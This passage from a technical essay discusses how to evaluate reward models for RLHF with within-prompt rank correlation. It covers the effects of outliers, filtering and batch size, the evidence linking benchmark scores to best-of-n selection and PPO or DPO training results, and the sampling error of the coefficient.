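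Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy have the same problem. If the model orders A to D at random, adding E raises the average tau from 0 to 0.4 and the average accuracy from 50% to 70%, because four of the ten pairs now include E and the model orders all four correctly.

Recognising a terrible response is a skill, and a reward model that ranked E first would deserve a low coefficient. But how much credit a reward model gets for this skill should depend on how often such responses occur in use. If one in 50 of the language model's responses is terrible, a test in which one in five is terrible gives the reward model far too much credit for catching them.

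### Landesberg's deliberately bad responses

The Chatbot Arena data had a fifth response to each prompt, which Landesberg left out of the main analysis. The smaller of the two Llama models had written it under instructions to be unhelpful. Including it changed the judge's results considerably:

| Measure | Four ordinary responses | With the bad response |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all responses | 0.47 | 0.82 |
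| Pairs in the right order, leaving out ties | 67.6% | 88.2% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 67.2% |

The judge was right on 98.2% of the untied pairs of one ordinary and one bad response. For the overall figure to reach 88.2%, these pairs must have made up about two-thirds of those counted, although they are only four of the ten possible pairs in a batch of five. Their share was this high because the judge gave many ordinary responses tied scores, and this measure leaves out tied pairs. As Landesberg added more of these easy pairs, the overall correlation rose as high as 0.89, but the judge was no better at ranking the ordinary responses.

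The jump in recovery may be more surprising, because recovery measures the value of the response that the judge picks. It happens because a bad response lowers the average value of a random pick, so a judge gets credit just for avoiding it. In Landesberg's example, four responses have labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A judge that scores all four equally has to pick at random, so its recovery is zero. Adding a response with a label of 0.10 that the judge always avoids lowers the average random pick from 0.74 to 0.61. The judge's average pick is still worth 0.74, but its recovery rises to 45%.

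These results compare one judge with itself on the same labels, so uncertainty about which model produced the scores and labels matters less here. The correlations combine data from different prompts and are not rank ICs, but the pair and recovery figures show that the effect also occurs within prompts.

### Outliers in translation research

Mathur and colleagues found the same problem in the 2019 translation evaluation. They removed translation systems with unusually high or low human scores and recomputed each metric's Pearson correlation with the remaining human scores.

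| Metric and language pair | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-2, English–German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, English–German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM, English–German | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BLEU, English–Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| YiSi-2, English–Russian | −0.77 | 0.13 |

Without two outliers among the 22 English–German systems, YiSi-2 had no relationship with human judgement. The outliers also made BLEU look almost as good as ESIM, and removing them made the gap between the two metrics six times as large. The English–Russian result was in the opposite direction because YiSi-2 gave a poor system a very high score, which hid that its other scores were close to random.

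Rank correlation would have been distorted less. A scorer that orders 20 systems at random and puts two terrible ones below them gets an average Spearman correlation of 0.25, far below 0.92. The organisers had used Spearman's correlation until 2014, but switched to Pearson's because Spearman's heavily penalised metrics for reordering systems with nearly equal scores.

Mathur and colleagues identified outliers from the human scores alone, because a response that looks unusual only in the metric's scores may be a genuine error by the metric. Their rule has three steps:

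1. Find the median human score and each system's distance from it.
2. Multiply the median of those distances by 1.483.
3. Remove any system whose distance is more than 2.5 times the result.

For the five responses above, the median is 86 and the median distance is 2, so the rule removes only E, the one response more than 7.4 points from 86. The rule works less well on short rating scales. With ratings of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 0, the median distance is zero, so the rule would remove the 3 as well as the 0. An evaluator can avoid relying on any rule by reporting the coefficient with and without the worst response.

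### How benchmark developers choose responses

Most benchmark developers filter their data for good reasons, such as removing doubtful labels, but filtering also changes the spread of quality. Removing borderline cases widens the spread, while removing bad responses narrows it.

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution and the correlation over all responses is 0.5. Removing the middle half of the responses, so that only clearly good and clearly bad ones remain, raises the correlation to 0.62. Keeping only the better half lowers it to 0.33. *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests* (2017) demonstrates the second effect in a simulation that selects students by their success, much as filtering by labels selects responses by their quality. A university admits every student and later picks out the most successful. The correlation between test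 scores and success is lower among those students, even though the university did not use the test to select them.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* combines several rules in the pass/fail section of its benchmark. The researchers had four language models write 32 responses to each prompt, keeping each model's responses separate. They removed prompts whose responses were all correct or all wrong. With some exceptions, they also removed prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct responses, partly because a lone correct answer to a multiple-choice question may be a lucky guess with nonsensical reasoning.

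Removing prompts whose responses all pass or all fail doesn't affect the mean rank IC, which already excludes them. Removing the nearly one-sided prompts raises it, because pass/fail labels put a low ceiling on those batches. Even a perfect scorer gets only 0.30 when one of 32 responses is correct, compared with 0.57 when four are correct, the fewest the filter allows. Removing lucky guesses should raise the coefficient further, since a reward model shouldn't be expected to favour them.

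Other rules have effects in both directions:

| Rule | Likely effect on the rank IC |
|---|---|
| Leave out pairs that people called a tie | Raises it by removing the closest pairs |
| Keep a response only if two automatic judges agree on its label | Raises it by removing borderline responses |
| Ask a language model for plainly bad responses | Raises it by widening the spread of quality |
| Ask a language model for subtle errors | Lowers it if the errors are harder to notice than natural ones |
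| Draw all responses to a prompt from one language model | Lowers it by narrowing the spread of quality |

Malik and colleagues produced the wrong answers differently for different parts of *RewardBench 2*. For the part on staying on topic, they rewrote each prompt slightly and used responses to the new version. A question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 might therefore have a wrong answer about the bomb's environmental effects. For the part on precise instructions, the wrong answers were ordinary responses that broke a rule such as "end every sentence with an emoji". The top reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, chose the right response 98.4% of the time on the first part and 66.3% on the second. Some of this gap must come from the tasks themselves, but off-topic answers are also easy to spot.

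A change in format can also look like a change in difficulty. Reward models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2*, which uses sets of four responses, than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. A reward model that scores the correct response above each wrong one 90% of the time would score it above all three only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The move from two responses to four could therefore account for much of the drop, even if the new responses were no harder to judge.

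### What to hold fixed in a comparison

The safest way to compare two reward models is to score the same responses with both and use the same labels. Batch size, spread and filters are then identical, so the comparison is fair for that set of responses, but the winner can still depend on which responses are in it. A reward model that orders A to D perfectly but puts E, the worst response, first has a rank IC of 0. One that orders A to D at random and puts E last averages 0.5. Without E, the first model gets 1 and the second averages 0. The developer has to decide whether responses like E are common enough to matter.

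Comparing results from two dates is harder because the language model that writes the responses has usually changed. A better language model may make fewer bad mistakes, which narrows the spread of quality and lowers the coefficient of an unchanged reward model. It also changes which prompts pass a filter. A problem that the older model solved half the time may drop out because the new one nearly always solves it.

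The researchers behind *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* point out that they can collect fresh human votes whenever they want their benchmark to cover current language models. This keeps the test relevant, but a score on the new votes isn't comparable with a score on the old ones. A developer can separate the two changes by keeping the old responses and scoring both sets with both reward models:

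| | Old responses | New responses |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward model | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| New reward model | 0.60 | 0.35 |

In this invented example, the developer who looks only at the latest result each time sees the coefficient fall from 0.50 to 0.35. The new reward model is better, since it has the higher coefficient in both columns, but the coefficient falls across each row because the new responses are harder to rank.

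If the old responses are no longer available, the range formula is a rough substitute. When the new responses have half the spread of quality, a correlation of 0.35 on them corresponds to about 0.60 at the old spread. The formula can't correct for differences in style or in the kinds of mistakes that a new language model may introduce. For a meaningful comparison, the evaluator should at least keep the number of responses per batch, the source and filtering of the prompts, the instructions to raters and the number of raters the same. They should also publish the standard deviation of the labels within prompts next to the coefficient, so that others can see whether the range has changed.

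## Whether a higher coefficient means better selection and training

People grade a reward model to find out whether it will choose good responses or train a good language model. For best-of-n selection, in theory and under simple assumptions, the correlation within prompts equals the share of the possible gain that the reward model achieves. There is no such formula for training, and experiments have found a much weaker relationship between the correlation and the quality of the trained language model.

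### The expected gain from best-of-n selection

Suppose that scores and quality are jointly normal among the responses to a prompt, with correlation $r$, and that quality has standard deviation $\sigma$. A response that scores one standard deviation above average is then, on average, $r\sigma$ better than a typical response. The expected gain from picking the top score instead of a random response is

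$$\text{gain} = r \times \sigma \times E_n,$$

where $E_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $E_n$ is 0.56 for two responses, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

A scorer with underlying correlation $r$ gains $r\sigma E_n$, and a perfect scorer, with $r=1$, gains $\sigma E_n$. Recovery is the ratio of these gains, so it equals $r$ for any number of responses. For Landesberg's main judge, whose scores often tied, recovery was slightly lower than the underlying correlation.

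A mean rank IC from small batches has to be converted to $r$ to find the recovery. On batches of four, a mean rank IC of 0.39 corresponds to an $r$ of 0.5, so the recovery is 50%.

A developer can also make up for a weak reward model by drawing more responses. With an $r$ of 0.5 and 16 responses, the expected gain is $0.88\sigma$, slightly more than the $0.82\sigma$ from an $r$ of 0.8 and four responses. But going from 16 responses to 100 takes about six times as much compute and increases the gain by only 42%.

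Investors have a similar formula. In their study of stock selection models, Zhang and colleagues calculated the difference in return between the fifth of stocks with the highest predictions and the fifth with the lowest. The top fifth of a normal distribution averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom fifth 1.40 below, so

$$\text{quintile spread} = 2.80 \times \mathrm{IC},$$

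measured in standard deviations of return. An IC of 0.05 gives a spread of 0.14. Their simulations matched the formula except when there were very few stocks and the true IC was close to zero.

The same reasoning applies to data filtering. The top 30% of a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a filter that keeps the top-scoring 30% of a pool raises average quality by 1.16 times the mixed-prompt correlation times the standard deviation of quality. In the HelpSteer test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, selecting with the six reward models produced 41% to 56% of the gain from selecting by the human ratings.

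All three results multiply a correlation by a constant, but the one for best-of-n selection is the most fragile. It depends on a single response at the extreme of the ranking, where a normal distribution is least likely to fit well, whereas an average over a fifth of 500 stocks depends on 100 of them.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

Suppose five responses, A to E, have qualities of 95, 75, 70, 65 and 45. A random pick is worth 70 on average.

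| Order by score | Rank IC | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 0.9 | 20% |
| A, B, C, E, D | 0.9 | 100% |
| A, E, D, C, B | 0 | 100% |

The first two orders each swap one pair of neighbours, so they have the same rank IC, but only one of them puts the best response first. The last order has no overall relationship with quality but still puts the best response first. Over many prompts, these differences tend to average out, unless the reward model is systematically worse at telling good responses apart than at spotting bad ones.

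Picking one response from several is also harder than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of language models that judge the work of research agents, found that judges were less accurate when picking a verified run from among four to seven flawed alternatives than when comparing it with one. Some of this drop comes simply from having more alternatives, as it did when *RewardBench 2* moved from pairs to sets of four.

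Rare but extreme errors do more damage. Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of responses perfectly. The other 1% are of ordinary quality but contain a phrase that gives them the highest scores. The mean rank IC is 0.98 at any batch size. Best-of-n selection works only if none of the $n$ candidates contains the phrase, so recovery is $0.99^n$.

| Responses drawn | Chance of drawing an overrated one | Recovery |
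|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 96% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 1,280 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

The gain in quality peaks at around 25 responses and then falls, while the winning score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means optimising the score so far that the real result gets worse. A rank IC computed on batches of four or five responses barely detects it, because most batches don't contain the responses that cause it.

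### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues ran the most direct test of the rank IC in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, first released in 2024 and published in 2025. They wanted to know which measure of a reward model best predicts the results of optimising a language model against that reward model.

Having people rate millions of responses is impractical, so the researchers used reward models instead. They trained ten from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of public preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the standard, treating its scores as the truth, and the other nine as candidates, which gave 90 pairings.

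They optimised the Llama model against every reward model in two ways, using 2,733 prompts. One was best-of-n selection with 1,280 responses to each prompt, or about 35 million responses and scores in all. The other was PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The outcome was

$$\frac{\text{gain from optimising the candidate}}{\text{gain from optimising the standard}},$$

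with both gains measured by the standard. For best-of-n selection, this is the same as recovery.

The researchers then drew five responses to each prompt, computed several measures for each one, and averaged each measure across prompts. The Spearman version is exactly a mean rank IC. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and the outcome.

| Measure of the reward model | Best-of-n | PPO |
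|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Pairwise accuracy, five responses | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Mean rank IC, five responses | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall's tau, five responses | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Pearson's correlation, five responses | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Best-of-5 recovery | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| NDCG, five responses | 0.655 | 0.658 |
| Chatterjee's xi, five responses | 0.677 | 0.688 |

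Chatterjee's xi is a newer rank correlation, which sorts the responses by one ranking and measures how much the other jumps between neighbours.

The mean rank IC did slightly better than accuracy, but most of its advantage came from using more responses. Going from two responses to five improved accuracy's correlation by 0.021 for best-of-n and 0.029 for PPO. Switching from accuracy to the rank IC on the same five responses added only 0.008 and 0.009. The results varied by 0.015 to 0.019 between random draws of responses, so the gain from switching could easily be due to chance.

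Although best-of-5 recovery measures the same skill as best-of-1,280 selection on a smaller scale, it predicted best-of-1,280 results no better than the rank IC did. This is to be expected if much of the outcome depends on responses too rare to appear in a batch of five.

### Which responses and how many

The choice of test responses mattered more than the choice of formula. Wen and colleagues found that pairwise accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs had a correlation of 0.753 with best-of-n results, higher than any figure in the table above. Its correlation with PPO results was 0.610, lower than most figures in the table.

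Taking the test responses from the language model being optimised did not reliably help. Of the four models tried as sources, this one gave the highest correlation with PPO results (0.648) but the lowest with best-of-n results (0.644).

The quality of the responses in a pair had a clearer effect. The researchers sorted the responses to each prompt by the standard's scores, then built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy was most informative on pairs of a middling and a poor response for best-of-n, and on pairs of a good and a middling response for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the language model further, so the reward model has to rank better responses correctly. This is not fully convincing, because picking one response out of 1,280 also depends on the very best ones. Pairs of excellent responses may be so close in quality that accuracy on them is mostly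 noise.

The rank IC treats all positions in the ranking alike, so neither result gives it an obvious advantage. An evaluator could compute it separately for the upper and lower halves of large batches.

Matching the prompts to the intended use helped with selection. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with best-of-n results on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. The pattern disappeared with PPO, where accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of only 0.145 with results on maths. This may be because training on one kind of prompt changes a language model's answers to others.

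Wen and colleagues also asked whether an evaluator should spend a fixed budget on more prompts or on more responses per prompt. Their results favor more responses per prompt when people rate responses one at a time, but the benefit is doubtful when people compare them in pairs. For a fixed total number of responses, which is the relevant constraint for ratings, more per prompt was generally better, though the advantage shrank as the total grew. For a fixed number of pairwise comparisons, extra responses helped less because sorting a longer list takes more comparisons. The benefit for best-of-n faded quickly when the budget was small, and there was no significant benefit for PPO.

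### Similar accuracy and different overoptimisation

If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normal, only part of any rise in the score is real. Wen and colleagues show that the real part is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2},$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of quality and $\sigma_z$ that of the noise. This fraction is the square of the correlation between score and quality. They calculated its relationship with pairwise accuracy numerically, but it has a simple form:

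$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arcsin r, \qquad \text{real share} = r^2.$$

At 75% accuracy, $r$ is 0.71 and half of the rise in the score is real, but at 67% only a quarter is. In this model, more optimisation would still always bring some improvement, because $r^2$ is never negative.

The experiments didn't always follow this curve. Quality hardly fell as the number of responses grew when the standard was the reward model trained on unflipped labels, but it eventually fell for nearly all the candidates when the standard was the model trained with 15% of its labels flipped. Pairings with similar accuracy behaved differently, so something other than the amount of noise must have mattered. Rare, badly overrated responses are a plausible cause, since they affect the top of a large sample without changing accuracy much.

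The design limits how far these results apply to people. Randomly flipping labels produces errors without a pattern, while real labels also contain shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. The standard was also a reward model, with the same architecture and nearly the same training data as the candidates, so it may share faults with them that human judges would notice.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

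Frick, Li and colleagues used real votes in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations. They trained a separate language model with each of nine popular reward models.

1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored them. Its top-scoring response became the "chosen" one, and a response from a randomly drawn place in its ranking became the "rejected" one.
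3. The researchers trained a copy of the Llama model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without using the scores themselves.
4. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models blind, along with three untrained ones, and cast 12,190 votes.

The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, produced a language model with an Arena score of 1216. The worst, Nemotron-4-340B, produced one with a score of 1172, lower than the 1178 the model had before training. A gap of 44 points means people would prefer the better model about 56% of the time. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly 10 points either way, so the differences among the bottom four, which scored between 1172 and 1176, are too small to rank them.

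The researchers then checked which measures of the nine reward models matched this outcome. Pairwise accuracy on human preferences matched it best. Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no relationship with it, which at first seems to count against the rank IC.

But this Spearman correlation compares rankings of 20 language models, not rankings of responses. Each language model's rank depends on how often the reward model preferred its responses, over about 1,600 of the 16,038 human-labelled pairs. A reward model can therefore make many mistakes on individual pairs and still rank the language models well if the mistakes cancel out. Gemini 1.5 Flash, used as a judge with one set of instructions, agreed with 63.0% of human votes and had a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge with different instructions, agreed with 65.3% but had a correlation of 0.85.

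DPO learns from individual pairs, so mistakes that cancel out in an overall ranking still harm training. A rank IC within each prompt counts those mistakes. Every batch in this dataset is a pair, so the mean rank IC matches the outcome exactly as well as accuracy, which was the best of all the measures tried.

The benchmark's pass/fail half has 32 responses to each prompt, so it is closer to a test of larger batches. In this half, AUC, which is closely related to the rank IC, correlated more strongly with the votes than the other measures did. However, Frick and colleagues rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 and pooled them instead of averaging over prompts.

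DPO is also an easy test for a measure based on ranks. The reward model only chose responses from a fixed set, so the size of the gaps between its scores didn't matter, and the language model couldn't find new responses that the reward model overrated.

### Good at selection and bad at training

Malik and colleagues tested *RewardBench 2* for both selection and training. In the selection test, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses to questions on maths, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with their results. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak language model. The researchers had tried stronger language models, but those gave too many correct responses for the choice to matter much. The correlation would therefore probably look weaker with a better generator.

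The training test used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | *RewardBench 2* score | Result of best-of-16 | Result of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two from the Tulu family with other training prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
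| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Three trained on deliberately flipped labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

Among the nine in the first row, a better benchmark score did not lead to better PPO results, and the correlation was slightly negative, at about −0.26. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each set of training runs. This may hide some differences, because a reward model that leads to overoptimisation late in training is judged on the result before the decline.

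The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but they hardly improved the language model in training. A less restrictive penalty on PPO didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the origins of the reward model and the language model.

Yet these reward models had ranked the Tulu model's own responses well in the selection test. The problem must therefore lie in something the test doesn't measure, such as the gaps between scores or how the reward model judges the new kinds of responses that appear during training. A rank IC computed on the starting model's responses would very likely have missed it too. The researchers recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

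A reward model's benchmark score can still predict training results when the benchmark suits the task. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of cultural knowledge and values in ten languages. They then used GRPO to train a Tulu model with 17 reward models and tested it on cultural tasks. Scores on their benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in results. Scores on a general benchmark translated into many languages explained less than 10% for the same reward models and training runs.

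### Why the gaps between scores matter

Reinforcement learning compares the scores of responses that the language model is likely to write. If those scores are nearly equal, the training signal is weak, however well the reward model ranks them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores over the language model's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

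$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

Cutting the variance to one eighth of its value doubles this minimum time. A reward model can therefore rank every response perfectly and still be arbitrarily slow to learn from.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several reward models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, served as the standard of quality. Five others learned from its preferences, each with a different share of training pairs generated by the Pythia model. They also made a compressed copy of the standard, which kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing variances.

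| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed copy of the standard | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The standard itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

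The compressed copy has a rank IC of 1 on every batch, but it improved the Pythia model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, one of the trained reward models even raised the model's score under the standard more than training on the standard itself did.

After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in quality, and accuracy on Pythia's responses had a correlation of −0.28. A simple average of variance and accuracy (on both kinds of responses) had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

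As the researchers point out, the negative figure for accuracy comes largely from including the compressed copy, which they designed to be accurate and slow. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's responses put the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The case for variance rests on the proof, the compressed copy, and a further experiment with publicly available reward models. In that experiment, the reward model with the highest variance raised its own score the most, but it was inaccurate, and quality did not rise with the score.

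The advantage of high variance is also mainly speed. In longer runs, the inaccurate reward models stopped improving quality sooner, and some began to reduce it. The accurate ones also reached the same quality while changing the language model less.

Best-of-n selection has no such problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. For reinforcement learning, an evaluator should report the spread of scores within prompts alongside the rank IC, measured on responses from the language model the developer intends to train. The spread depends on that language model as well as on the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may not be best for another.

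### Errors that do no harm in training

Some misrankings make little difference to reinforcement learning, and a few can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why by looking at how training changes the probability of each response. In the simplest case, the push on a response $y$ is

$$\text{push} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ is the average reward of the language model's responses.

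This means the rank IC counts in full two kinds of error that do little harm in training. One is misjudging a very unlikely response, whose push is close to zero whatever its reward. The other is misordering poor responses, such as ranking one last instead of third from last. Training normally makes responses with below-average reward less likely, so their exact order hardly matters.

The helpful errors involve mediocre answers. Suppose a language model gives a poor answer 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, and that their true rewards are 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.19. Training pushes the model towards each answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The push is $0.30 \times 0.41 = 0.123$ for the mediocre answer and $0.01 \times 0.81 = 0.008$ for the excellent one, so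 training favours the mediocre answer 15 times as strongly. If a faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01. The push towards the excellent answer then rises slightly, to 0.0099, and the push for the mediocre one becomes negative. Shang and colleagues prove that, with accurate rewards, training can get stuck near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

Their proofs cover a simplified language model with one prompt and exact gradients. To test the idea in practice, they built versions of ranking accuracy that account for how harmful each error is, and tried them on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. These versions usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

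It should be possible to adjust the rank IC in the same way, by weighting each response by how likely the language model is to write it and ignoring the order of responses with below-average scores. The weights would depend on the language model and change during training, so the adjusted rank IC would no longer be a property of the reward model alone.

### What nine or ten reward models can show

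Training experiments are expensive, so the evidence on training comes from very few reward models. Each reward model provides one data point, no matter how many prompts or votes went into it.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the outcome of training. With nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. They also compared many combinations of measures and prompt types, including 74 in their main charts. With nine data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and about four of 74 unrelated measures would reach significance by chance. The results are reasonable evidence that some measures work far better than others, but not of the exact order of the leading ones.

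Wen and colleagues had 90 pairings, but these reused the same ten reward models and are far from independent. Their paper also gives the correlation between accuracy and PPO results without a penalty as 0.610 in the main experiment and 0.484 in an appendix on penalties, though the two figures appear to measure the same quantity. The difference of 0.009 between the rank IC and five-response accuracy is therefore not evidence that either measure is better.

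A single unusual reward model can also account for most of a correlation. Across all 17 of Malik and colleagues' training runs, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. It falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model, which was trained on flipped labels and scored 6.1 on the benchmark. The benchmark clearly detects a broken reward model, but a developer choosing between two decent ones needs it to detect smaller differences in quality.

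The opposite problem arises when the reward models are too similar. In *R-Align* (2026), a study of reward models that write out their reasoning, accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76%, which is a mean rank IC of 0.46 to 0.52. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with the results of RLHF, compared with 0.95 for a stricter score that also checked the reasoning behind each judgement. Accuracy might have correlated more strongly with the results if the reward models had differed more, but developers usually have to choose from a shortlist of similar ones.

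Ma and colleagues ranked reward models by their scores on a personalisation benchmark and by actual results, and found Spearman correlations between the rankings of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations for two rival benchmarks were between 0.03 and 0.14. All these figures are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the rankings contained only six reward models. Two random rankings of six items have a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

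Studying selection takes much less compute, because nobody has to train a language model for each reward model. The correlation of 0.87 that Malik and colleagues found across 113 reward models has a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.91.

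## Sampling error and real variation between batches

A reward model can be equally good on every prompt and still get very different rank ICs from one batch to the next. In a batch of four responses, a reward model that orders them at random has a one in six chance of a rank IC of 0.8 or more, and the same chance of −0.8 or less. A single batch of that size therefore provides almost no evidence of a reward model's quality, and an evaluator needs to know how many batches to average.

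### How far one batch can be off

If the scores have no relationship with the labels, every order of the scores is equally likely, and the standard deviation of the rank IC is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. To see why, shift and scale both sets of ranks so that each adds up to zero and its squares add up to one. The rank IC is then $\sum_i a_i b_i$. Over all possible orders of the scores, $a_i^2$ averages $1/n$, and the product of two different $a$'s averages $-1/(n(n-1))$. The variance is therefore

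$$E[\rho^2] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i b_i^2 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} b_i b_j = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n(n-1)} = \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

This argument does not depend on the ranks being distinct, so the result also holds for tied labels with average ranks. *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for large samples with a more general argument.

The coefficient varies less when the reward model has some skill, because it can't go above 1. Xu and colleagues derived an exact formula for normally distributed data, which gives these standard deviations:

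| Responses in the batch | No association | Underlying correlation 0.5 | Underlying correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Averaging over many batches removes most of this noise. The standard error of the mean over $M$ independent batches is the standard deviation of one batch divided by $\sqrt{M}$. With 1,000 prompts and four responses to each, the standard error is $0.58/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.018, so a 95% interval extends about 0.036 on either side of the mean.

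In practice, the evaluator can estimate the standard error of the mean from the observed scores, without the theoretical value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends dividing the standard deviation of the scores across questions by the square root of the number of questions. This works for rank ICs too, and the result includes any real differences between prompts.

If a reward model has no skill, the way an evaluator divides a fixed set of responses into batches hardly affects the precision. With 4,000 responses, the standard error is 0.022 for 2,000 pairs, 0.018 for 1,000 batches of four, and 0.016 for 250 batches of 16.

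### An illusion of variation

The same problem affects investment analysis, where Coggin and Hunter warned in 1983 that an IC computed on 30 stocks varies randomly by plus or minus 0.35, while the IC for the whole New York Stock Exchange is unlikely to exceed 0.10. A firm that compared its analysts this way would see what Coggin and Hunter called an "illusion of massive variation", in which some analysts seemed excellent and others poor even if they all had the same skill.

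They then found that, in real records, sampling error alone accounted for the large changes over time in the ICs of two well-known valuation models, from Wells Fargo and Value Line. It also accounted for all the differences in IC between individual analysts. The researchers concluded that any real differences between analysts would have to show up in some measure other than the IC.

Zhang and colleagues simulated how wide the noise is at different numbers of stocks. For a model with a true IC of 0.05, which is good by investors' standards, 95% of the simulated values fell in these ranges:

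| Stocks | Range of the measured IC |
|---|---|
| 50 | −0.222 to 0.326 |
| 500 | −0.040 to 0.133 |
| 5,000 | 0.023 to 0.077 |

These are Pearson correlations, but rank correlations behave almost identically at values this low. With 500 stocks, a good model has a negative IC in about one month in eight by chance alone.

Yet when Zhang and colleagues turned to published records of real signals, they found far more variation than luck could produce. They treated each month's IC as a constant plus sampling error plus a real change specific to that month. The last two are independent, so their variances add up:

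$$\text{observed variance} = \text{real variance} + \frac{1}{N-3},$$

where $N$ is the number of stocks. One signal, earnings relative to share price, had a standard deviation of 0.122 across months in a universe of 3,000 stocks. Sampling error explains only 0.018 of that, which leaves a real standard deviation of 0.121. (Standard deviations don't subtract directly, but their squares do.) Across the 22 records, real changes made up between 82% and 98% of the variance.

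The number of stocks may explain much of the disagreement with Coggin and Hunter, at least about analysts. Suppose an analyst's true IC has a standard deviation of 0.09 across periods, which is typical of the signals that Zhang and colleagues tabulate. With 30 stocks, this variation raises the standard deviation of the observed IC only from 0.19 to 0.21, and an even chance of detecting the difference would require around 100 periods. Most reward model batches are much smaller than 30, so real variation between them is even easier to miss.

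### Subtracting the noise

The same subtraction works for reward models. Suppose the rank ICs on a benchmark with four responses per prompt have a standard deviation of 0.60. The observed variance is 0.36 and the sampling variance is $1/3$, so the real standard deviation is

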